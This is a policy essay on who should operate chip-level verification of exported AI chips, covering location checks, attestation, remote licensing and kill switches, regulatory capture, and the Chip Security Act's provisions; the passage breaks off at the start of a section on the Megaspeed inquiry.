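# Who should run chip-level verification of AI hardware, and how to keep the operator in check

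## What chip-level verification is and what its operator controls

Chip-level verification means using features in or attached to AI chips to check claims about where the chips are or how their owners use them. These chips are data-centre processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run large AI models. A government that restricts chip exports may want proof that a shipment is still in the country named on its licence. Two governments that agree to limit the training of very large models may each want proof of what the other's chips have been computing. The body, or group of bodies, that runs the verification system is its operator. The operator learns more about the world's computing power than most others can, and under some designs it could also switch part of it off.

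One such system is already in wide use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs will have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, uses the tool's records in its audits.

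### Why chips are a point of control

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) begins its case for governing AI through hardware with the fact that chips are physical objects a supplier can withhold, while anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule can target them without affecting phones, cars or home computers. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips and cost billions of dollars, which only a handful of developers can afford. TSMC in Taiwan dominates fabrication, Nvidia dominates design, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines for the most advanced production lines. A rule that binds those firms therefore covers most advanced chips before their first sale.

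Computing power, or "compute", can also be counted, and the number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this among the reasons for regulating chips, but warns that the leverage chips give regulators may not last. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. China is building its own chip industry. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds, which weakens the assumption that large training runs happen in a few visible places. In Ansari's scenarios, which are not based on a forecasting model, the leverage erodes by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and lasts until about 2036 in the optimistic one.

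### From reporting a location to refusing work

The least intrusive form of chip-level verification checks where a chip is. A landmark server (a computer at a known place) sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and returns the answer, and the server times the exchange to estimate how far away the chip can be. The exchange reveals nothing about the work the chip is doing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version has run on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia has developed its own version, which relies on delays to Nvidia-run servers. The method does not work in transit, because a chip in a crate cannot answer a challenge.

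A chip's attestation is a signed statement about its own state. As Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence, a software agent collects measurements from the GPU, the chip signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's own root of trust, and an Nvidia service compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners of the older Hopper chips can use the monitoring service, but without attestation. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, but not what the chip has been computing.

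Attesting to the workload is much harder. The usual proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. A developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model. Ansari classes this as a research problem. The 2024 design paper that the taxonomy draws on found that trusted execution environments on GPUs did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000. Nvidia planned to add multi-chip support. Another idea is to have firmware save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors can replay selected stretches. So far this is only a sketch of a protocol.

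A renewable licence lets the operator control chips as well as monitor them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme, known as offline licensing. Each chip is licensed for a limited number of operations, and once it has used them up, it slows down sharply or stops until an outside authority grants more. The most detailed circuit design, which Ansari summarises, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block issues a random number, waits for the authority to sign it, and checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the silicon. The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

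Such a licence is a kill switch, a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely. The chip is disabled without any command if the authority stops answering, whether on purpose or because its servers have failed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a milder variant in which the verifier sees licence activity but cannot veto it. Some US lawmakers have wanted the stronger kind. Congressman Bill Foster, a former chip designer, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting. Intel already sells a commercial version of the idea, processor features that customers unlock with a licence, but no one has shown a version for AI chips that withstands tampering by a motivated owner with a laboratory.

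In the most intrusive designs, the chip or a component beside it would examine work and block whatever violates a ruleset, a set of machine-readable rules such as a ceiling on operations or on the number of chips that may work together. One such design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed secure component with updatable rules. Another, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, would keep traffic between a chip and anything outside its approved group below one gigabyte per second. Neither exists as a product, and training methods that need little communication are already making the second less effective.

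Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, including these designs: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records, power metering, physical inspection and ordinary export controls are rated as deployable. Software-based location checks were rated as near-term in April 2026, but Nvidia's rollout has since made that rating out of date. On-chip metering and off-switches, which a treaty between rivals would need most, still require research. They would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, but Baker and colleagues also regard the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved. There is therefore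 still time to decide who should be able to stop chips, although the job of locating them is already going to the manufacturer.

### A worked example: 5 milliseconds from Singapore

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives a valid reply 5 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. That is the figure in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The signal had to go out and come back, so each leg took at most 2.5 milliseconds:

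maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed = 2.5 ms × 200 km/ms = 500 km

The chip is somewhere within 500 km of the server, which rules out China but does not separate Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, some 300 km away. A smuggler might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre, so a strict calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. That widens the radius to 750 km. The stricter check will often fail to confirm the location of chips that haven't been smuggled, perhaps in more than half of cases by IAPS's estimate, because real internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues.

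A fast reply proves that the responding device is near, because a chip's owner cannot make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The owner can delay a reply, however, so a slow one proves very little. Precision depends on having a server close by. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports tests of this on rented GPUs. One test, of a Blackwell B200, used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of devices that time internet connections. The nearest probe recorded 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that probe. Together, the probes placed the machine within 44 km of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. In a sparser test, on a machine in Sofia, the probes could only narrow the location to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and Reykjavik could not be ruled out.

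Those figures depend on several things that the speed of light does not guarantee, one of which is that the server is at its registered location. One of the 169 probes in the B200 test appeared to get a reply from far away in under a millisecond, which is impossible; its registered location was wrong. The error stood out because it was inconsistent with the results from the other 168 probes. If that probe had been the only landmark, there would have been nothing to compare it with. A server registered in Singapore but actually in Shenzhen would make every chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

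The server also has to report accurate timings. Avellar and Grunewald observe that an attacker who takes over a landmark server can falsify the travel times without tampering with the network, and the server's owner can do the same. The reply must also come from the right chip. If someone extracts the chip's private key, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns, another device can reply in its place, so a device near the Singapore server could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be nearby. A manufacturer that installs the keys and keeps copies could do this without extracting them.

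Some researchers have tried to reduce the trust this requires. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a location protocol meant to stay reliable when some of the landmark servers are dishonest. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Alpay and Alpay also reached 100%, using tiny differences in memory timing, but their two chips were different models, which are easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model. Fingerprinting would still require a trusted party to keep the register that links each fingerprint to a chip.

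### The six powers of an operator

One body could do all the jobs in the Singapore example, or several could share them. An operator can have up to six powers: setting the rules, holding the keys, taking the measurements, keeping the records, judging violations and imposing penalties. Avellar and Grunewald's plan for location checks under US export law shows who might hold each power. The plan itself assigns the keys, servers and records; the other assignments follow from the US government's existing powers.

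| Power | What it means for a location check | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Deciding which chips must report, and how often | BIS |
| Holding the keys | Giving each chip the secret key with which it signs | Chip maker |
| Taking the measurements | Running the landmark servers and timing replies | Chip maker, after the exporter or user starts a check at BIS's request |
| Keeping the records | Storing the results | Chip maker |
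| Judging violations | Deciding whether a late or missing reply points to a breach | BIS |
| Imposing penalties | Fines and prosecutions | BIS for civil penalties, the Justice Department for criminal cases |

Relying on the manufacturer is practical because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, whereas a chip maker could write the firmware for under $1 million and run the servers for $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But one company would then hold the keys, measurements and records.

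Suppose a customer in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips and secretly ships them to China. The maker notices that the chips have stopped responding, but it doesn't want to lose the customer or explain the sale. If it has kept copies of the keys, it can sign replies for the missing chips. It can also enter believable times, because it owns the servers. BIS will then receive a clean log, with no evidence from outside the company to contradict it.

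If an independent auditor held the landmark servers and their logs, and nothing else changed, the maker could still forge signatures, but each forged reply would have to reach the auditor's server within a few milliseconds. The maker would need equipment near that server, and an inspector could find the site and its staff. The auditor could not forge replies alone, because it has no keys. Fraud would therefore require either a physical decoy or collusion between the maker and the auditor. Publishing the raw measurements would also help. Alpay and Alpay recorded the public identifier of their B200 measurement so that anyone can fetch the timings and repeat the calculation.

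Renewable licences would make it harder to keep judgment separate from penalty. Under ordinary export law, an agency investigates, reaches a finding and then imposes a penalty that the accused can contest. With renewable licences, whoever holds the signing key judges and penalises in a single act by declining to renew. The chip stops at once, and any appeal comes afterwards.

### Capture and entrenchment

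Splitting powers is a precaution against an operator that stops doing its job. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry with political weight can get things from the state that it can't get from the market, above all protection from new competitors. Stigler supported the argument with data on US truck weight limits and occupational licensing. If he is right, one should normally expect an industry to capture its regulator. O'Gara and colleagues start from nearly the opposite premise, that government bodies are more likely than companies to pursue safety free of commercial influence. Much of the case for a public operator depends on which premise holds.

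In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by intent and action, consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. To prove it, one has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry worked to cause that move. Weak enforcement alone doesn't prove capture. If BIS caught few smugglers, its shortage of money would explain the record equally well.

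For an operator of chip-level verification, capture should be defined somewhat more widely, as steering the operator away from its stated purpose to serve the firms it checks or one government. Ansari names capture by established AI companies as a danger of central control over compute, but does not say how to recognise it. Evidence of capture by the firms checked would be of the kind Carpenter and Moss ask for. For example, thresholds might shift after a company's private requests, or findings against large customers might disappear between the inspector's draft and the final report. Following Stigler, one would also look for rules that cost an established company little and a newcomer a great deal.

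Capture by one government would show different signs. The operator might treat the same late reply as a fault in one country and as smuggling in another. It might pass location records to an intelligence service that has no right to them, or take an order by telephone to cut off a buyer, outside the written procedure. The term "capture" fits an international body or a private firm better than a national agency, whose duty is to serve its own government. An agency is captured in this sense if ministers use the system for purposes outside its statute, such as winning a concession in a trade dispute.

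Entrenchment is the operator's use of its position to extend its powers or make itself hard to replace. It can happen without outside influence, and an honest operator that believes in its mission may be especially prone to it. The evidence comes from comparing what the operator now does with what its founding document permitted, and from how hard it would be to hand the work to someone else. Some of the evidence may be in the hardware. In the licensing circuit described above, the public key is fixed in the silicon, so whoever has the matching private key keeps the power to license the chip for as long as it runs, regardless of any later law or treaty.

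### The candidates

A national agency such as BIS has legal authority and can punish, but it answers to one government and lacks staff. A manufacturer already has the keys, the servers and the engineers, but the firms it would check are its customers. Outside auditors are a possible middle option. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit them, though no accreditation system exists yet, and much would depend on who chooses and pays them.

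An international body could run verification for states that do not trust each other's agencies. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, alongside an agreement among chip-producing states that could require location verification and remote enforcement in new chips. A chip agency with a kill switch would have more direct power than the nuclear agency, which works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

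The remaining candidate is a group of separate key holders who can act only together, for instance through a threshold signature, which is valid only if a set number of them sign. No firm or government could then stop a chip or approve a forbidden training run by itself. Ansari rates this kind of shared control over training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

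## The Chip Security Act: the US Commerce Department as operator

The US Congress is close to choosing a national agency as the operator for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Secretary of Commerce, acting through BIS, responsible for checking that data-centre chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. On 8 December 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Act's measures. As of 9 December the bill was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, and then the Senate would have to pass it and the president sign it.

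### From a stand-alone bill to the defence bill

Members of the House introduced the Act as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By the end of August, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had redrafted it as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In late June, Huizenga filed a longer version as an amendment to the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

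Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so sponsors of other measures like to attach them to it. That approach was less reliable than usual in 2026. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason.

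The chip measures gained support late in the year, as lawmakers looked into China's access to US chips and Nvidia's links to a company called Megaspeed. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, backed them for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later Rogers published the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, and its three chip measures would give Congress new powers over chip exports, limit sales of chipmaking equipment, and require businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

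The Korean newspaper article *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) adds that the December text requires exported data-centre AI chips to have a security mechanism against diversion, and that these could include chips Korean companies buy from Nvidia. Neither press account covers the deadlines, the waiver or the kill-switch clause. The June draft covers all three in detail, but negotiators had more than five months to change it before the December text.

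### Which chips, and what counts as a check

The June draft covers advanced AI chips and the computers built around them, as identified by BIS's existing export classification numbers, plus anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It excludes central processing units, network switches, and hardware neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The Secretary must keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-centre hardware.

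The requirement applies when a company exports a chip, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that left the US before the rule took effect therefore seems not to be covered as long as it stays in the same country with the same user. This gap is sizeable in the early years because it includes every chip already installed abroad.

Each covered chip needs a "chip security mechanism", which need not be part of the chip. The draft permits a periodic audit or inventory at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips, a company's attestation (a certified report that all the chips are accounted for), or the landmark-server location check described earlier. The Secretary may also accept any other method that demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. The definition joins these options with "or",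 so one is enough, and the Secretary decides which. BIS could therefore run the entire scheme on paperwork and site visits.

The attestation route favours American companies. A company headquartered in the US, or its subsidiary, can vouch for its own chips if it certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control over their operation, repair and disposal. A foreign company can do so only if the Secretary has determined that it is reliable. Read literally, the text applies the control condition only to US companies and their subsidiaries. This looks like a drafting error, because it would hold the more trusted group to the stricter test.

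Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian competitor run neighbouring data centres in Johor, each with 10,000 chips. The American company could file a certified report from time to time. The Malaysian one would have to admit auditors or answer pings, unless the Secretary had declared it reliable. The requirements differ because a US company that lies to BIS has assets and executives within reach of US courts. But the American company would then be producing the evidence used to check it. If its employees had secretly sold chips, the report would reveal this only if the company's internal controls had caught it.

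BIS has already made a similar distinction. Its interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the agency considers higher-risk for diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

For location pings, the June draft requires a "trusted" landmark server but includes no test for trust and no rule about who may own the server. The choice of owner matters because whoever owns the server can falsify the timings, as the Singapore example showed. Commerce would have to settle who may own the server in the regulations.

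### What companies would have to report

The draft allows, but does not oblige, the Secretary to make companies report problems with checks to BIS. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, the company would have reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before it had to report the failure. Even a broken network card or a landmark server that stayed offline too long could therefore lead to a report. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable a mechanism or feed it false data.

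This wording puts the burden on the company that has the chip. BIS does not have to find the chip in Shenzhen first, which would be nearly impossible in most cases. But a strict location check might fail for more than half of compliant chips, by the IAPS estimate cited earlier, and BIS has too few staff to follow up on all of them. It would have to choose which failures to investigate, and the draft sets no criteria for that choice.

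Commerce would also have to decide exactly who must report. The June text requires the Secretary to seek public feedback on the categories of people covered, how they should share information securely and how they should submit reports. The proposed regulations must also explain how the rules can apply in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws restrict sending such information abroad.

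### The timetable and the objections to it

The dates in the right-hand column assume that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026 and that the June deadlines survive.

| Step | Deadline in the June draft | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce begins to assess possible mechanisms | On enactment | 31 December 2026 |
| Report to Congress with recommendations | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
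| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exports | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Last of three further annual reviews | 5 years | 31 December 2031 |
| Stronger mechanisms required after the last review, if the Secretary wants them | 2 years after that review | 31 December 2033 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these periods are far too long, and that some exceed Rehman's own estimate of how soon highly advanced AI will arrive. A rule is of little use if it takes effect after the computing power it was meant to track has already been used. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, was working from the March text, but the one-year deadline is the same in both versions.

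Rehman also gives part of the answer, which is that the deadlines are maximums and Commerce could act sooner. BIS can move fast. Its November rule on remote access took effect on the day of publication, and the agency took comments for 60 days afterwards. Nvidia's tracking tool is already running, so Commerce would not have to wait for someone to invent a mechanism.

The main requirement causes a less visible delay by limiting the first rule to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If engineers worked out in mid-2027 how to make a location check much harder to fool, the Secretary could not use this provision to require the improvement in that first rule, and would have to wait for the later reviews or use other export powers. The limit protects chip makers from being ordered to build something that does not exist yet, which is a reasonable concern because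 many of the mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy are still at the research stage.

### Audits that the owner can see coming

Rehman also objects that the definition requires periodic on-site audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date can prepare for the audit, and Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise for this reason.

A simple calculation shows how much surprise is worth. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips and 1,000 of them are gone. An auditor arrives unannounced and asks to see 50 chips, picked at random from the list of serial numbers. Each pick has roughly a 90% chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so:

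chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

An auditor could check fifty chips in an afternoon. But an owner with a month's notice can bring missing chips back for the visit, and then even a complete inventory would not reveal that any had been missing. If the auditor counts chips without reading their serial numbers, the owner can substitute borrowed ones.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because "periodic" does not rule out surprise. Commerce could require unannounced visits in its regulations, and audits are only one of the permitted mechanisms. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls also authorises the Secretary to conduct "post-shipment verifications", in which officials check that goods reached the right buyer, and investigations abroad where the applicable law allows them. The main risk is that Commerce picks the least demanding reading.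 Scheduled visits are easier to arrange with a foreign host and more pleasant for the customer, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has no reason to ask for unannounced ones.

### Duties that became optional

The bill became more flexible as it moved through the House. The August 2025 text required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". By March 2026, the mechanism had to allow reliable verification of whether anyone had diverted the chip. Location verification could satisfy this requirement, but so could an on-site audit.

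The requirement to report to BIS also became weaker. Under the August text, the Secretary had to impose a notification requirement on each person with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips. Under the June draft, the final rule "may include a reporting requirement", so the Secretary could leave it out and still comply with the bill.

A small change in wording between March and June may matter more than either. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that the Secretary writes and sends to Congress after 210 days. A cautious Secretary could recommend only yearly attestations, and the duty that took effect five months later would then require nothing more. The recommendations must describe mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling",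 but they must also be cost-effective and preserve US technology leadership, and the Secretary decides whether they meet all three requirements.

According to Busan Ilbo, the December text at least keeps some kind of mandatory check. Whether companies must report failures to BIS is the detail most worth comparing with the June draft, because without those reports the agency would have to look for each failure itself.

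It is harder to establish who wanted these changes. Rehman notes that the May 2025 bill had shorter deadlines and assumes, without offering evidence, that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened them. The deadline for the main requirement was already one year by August 2025, so any pressure that lengthened it must have come in the bill's first three months. The industry did oppose the bill, even though Nvidia had privately told Congressman Foster that the tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, opposition followed by a weaker text is a reason to investigate but not proof. Legislators also loosen technical mandates because they do not trust themselves to pick a technology.

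### Who would hold each of the six powers

| Power | Holder under the June draft | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy | How much weight the other departments' views carry |
| Holding the keys | In practice chip designers, if Commerce chooses pings | Who may keep copies |
| Taking the measurements | An auditor, the company with the chips, or the landmark server's owner; the Secretary may also check | Who hires the auditor or owns the server |
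| Keeping the records | Secretary of Commerce, who may build a central record | How long to keep it |
| Judging violations | BIS | How to sort honest failures from suspicious ones |
| Imposing penalties | BIS for civil penalties, the Justice Department for criminal cases | Little: any violation counts as an ordinary export-control violation |

The biggest change from Avellar and Grunewald's plan is that the Secretary of Commerce, rather than the chip maker, could keep the records. The June draft allows the Secretary to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that has left the US, and to maintain a record of each one's location and current end user. To compile this record, the Secretary could demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips.

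An agency that wants to notice missing chips needs a list of the chips that should be there. Over time, this list would become a register of most of the advanced computing power outside the US and China, because American companies design most of the chips. It would show which foreign companies are expanding and how much capacity an allied government has bought. The draft ties the list to the bill's purposes, which provides some protection, but it has no rule on deleting entries.

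The Secretary may also vary the required mechanisms "by geographical region and by party". Much of this is sensible, because a data centre in Norway and a three-month-old trading company in a known smuggling hub don't need the same scrutiny, and BIS doesn't have the budget to treat them equally. But the permitted grounds include "foreign policy objectives" as well as the risk of diversion. An unequal standard, suggested earlier as one of the signs of capture by a government, would be lawful under this clause. A Secretary could lighten the checks on one country during trade talks and tighten them on another. The Secretary can also add "any other country" to the list of destinations, beyond those under a US arms embargo, without having to meet any criteria.

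The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns in its November rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tougher chip licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. Verification records would be an obvious source for deciding which countries tolerate evasion. Foreign governments would have to accept that judgement from an agency of the government that sets the tariffs.

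The Secretary can waive the requirements only after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have not dealt with foreign chips that are available in volume and free of such mechanisms. A complaint from Nvidia about costs would therefore not be enough on its own. At least 30 days before using the waiver, the Secretary must send three congressional committees a detailed quantitative analysis. The committees cannot block the waiver, though Congress could pass a law in response. The draft does not specify whether the waiver must apply to everyone or can benefit a single company.

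### The kill-switch clause

Chip makers and foreign buyers have worried that a tracking law would lead to remote shutdown. The June draft addresses this worry with a rule of construction that is easy to mistake for a ban. It says that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip work only within a permitted area.

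The word "direct" limits the clause to what Congress is ordering the Secretary to do. Nothing in the draft prohibits the Secretary from requiring a kill switch. Another rule of construction preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law, so if those powers already allow BIS to make a remote off-switch a condition of a licence, the clause would not remove that authority.

The bill's text might also offer a route. The two-year review must cover methods the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips, which could include making a stolen chip stop working. After the review, the Secretary may require "enhanced" mechanisms.

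There are good arguments against that reading. A chip security mechanism has to verify something, which a plain off-switch doesn't do, so the Secretary would have to combine it with a location check. The draft also requires the Secretary to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when setting enhanced requirements, and a remote off-switch is a serious cybersecurity risk. Most lawyers would probably take a clause that mentions kill switches by name as a sign that Congress did not want them. Even so, the clause does not prohibit them. A company that wanted certainty would need two or three words changed in the final law, so the December text is worth checking for those changes.

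The Act's main requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad, and a rule of construction confirms that the section does not direct the Secretary to apply it to chips in the United States. This keeps BIS from using the law to monitor American AI companies, which matters to anyone worried about government surveillance of domestic data centres. But chips that a smuggler buys in Texas and ships out illegally need not have a verification mechanism, though they would if the designer installed the same firmware everywhere. The scheme also could not verify a treaty limiting AI training in both the US and China, because it would not cover most of the chips in the US.

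### Who could see the records

The June draft applies two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the new system. One of them, section 1761(h), requires BIS to withhold from the public any information it obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements or enforcement work, and the Freedom of Information Act does not override this. The Secretary can release such information only after finding that publication is in the national interest.

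Chip locations would fall under that rule. Secrecy makes sense here, since a public list of where a bank or a foreign ministry keeps its AI servers would help burglars and spies. But the rule would also cover failures. Outsiders could not see how many chips had stopped responding, which customers BIS had chosen not to pursue, or whether the agency was stricter with one country than with another. The public checks suggested in the Singapore example, such as publishing the raw timings, would depend on the Secretary's permission or on companies volunteering their own data.

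Agencies can share information more freely within the government. Those that enforce export law must exchange what they need for enforcement, and BIS may share records with other departments "on a case-by-case basis". BIS could therefore pass location data to an intelligence agency as an ordinary administrative decision, and foreign customers would have no way of knowing.

Congress has the best access of anyone outside the executive branch. The chair and the most senior minority-party member of a committee with jurisdiction can each request any of the information, so the minority party does not need the majority's consent to see it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, also has access. Committees may publish what companies submitted in confidence only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

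On 19 November 2026 the committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, used this power to publish BIS records on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Some approvals were for exports to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. The press release *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) calls the disclosure the most detailed in the history of the 2018 Act. It attributes the decision to publish to the chairman's own authority and mentions no vote of the full committee, although the statute gives that decision to the committee when the information is confidential.

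The disclosure gave outsiders a rare chance to judge the agency's decisions. It also showed companies that a committee chair may publish what they give BIS. A chair might be tempted to publish a register of chip locations too.

### What the courts could not do

Section 1762, the other provision, removes most of the usual legal controls on a federal agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can ask a federal court to strike it down as arbitrary, and courts can also order an agency to act when it has unlawfully failed to. Section 1762 exempts export-control functions from both the rulemaking requirements and this court review, with two exceptions, one of which preserves a formal agency hearing for companies facing civil penalties.

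Congress has long treated export controls this way. The Export Administration Act of 1979 shielded the Commerce Department from ordinary court review, and according to a study from the National Academies Press, it was the only major export-control statute to do so. The usual justification is that courts are poorly equipped to review decisions about security and foreign policy, and that a long public comment period gives smugglers advance notice of new rules.

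The June draft restores some of the procedural protections that section 1762 removes. It orders Commerce to publish proposed regulations, seek public feedback on several specific questions, and consult chip companies, security and privacy experts, and academics. The consultation must be "robust", but it takes place "in a manner determined appropriate by the Secretary". The draft does not restore the right to sue. If Commerce held one closed meeting with three chip companies and called it consultation, the people left out would have no claim under the Administrative Procedure Act.

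The exemption limits challenges both to the rules Commerce issues and to its failure to issue them. The American supplier of a Singaporean cloud company could not ask a court to strike down a rule for treating that customer unfairly. It could probably still claim that the rule was unconstitutional or that the Secretary had acted outside the statute altogether, but those cases are much harder to win. If Commerce let the one-year deadline pass without issuing any rule, a group that wanted stricter controls could not use the ordinary procedure to compel one. Holding Commerce to the bill's requirements would therefore depend on what Congress was willing to do.

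Congress would get regular information for that purpose, though not always the most useful information. The required reports cover which mechanisms Commerce is considering, what they cost, and how easily someone could defeat them. The June draft doesn't require figures on failed checks, on investigations that BIS dropped, or on how the rules differed between countries and companies. The committees could still demand those figures, but they would have to think to ask for them. The reviews also end five years after enactment, while the powers have no expiry date.

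Existing law also requires the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, with an explanation, before amending the export regulations. The December bill would go further for sales to China. According to Busan Ilbo, it would bar sales of the most capable chips for at least 18 months. For less capable chips, Commerce would have to send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 15 days before approving it. The June draft requires comparable notice for only one verification decision, a waiver. If the Secretary relaxed the checks on a single buyer without changing the regulations, a committee would learn of it only by asking.

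## The Megaspeed inquiry: can the export-control agency act independently?

While Congress was deciding whether to give BIS these duties, it was also examining how the agency had handled a suspected smuggler. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect it of routing some of them to China. By 9 December 2026, prosecutors had charged three men with diverting servers to China, partly on Megaspeed's behalf. The company was not a defendant, and no inquiry had reported whether anyone improperly slowed the case.

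### From first suspicion to an indictment

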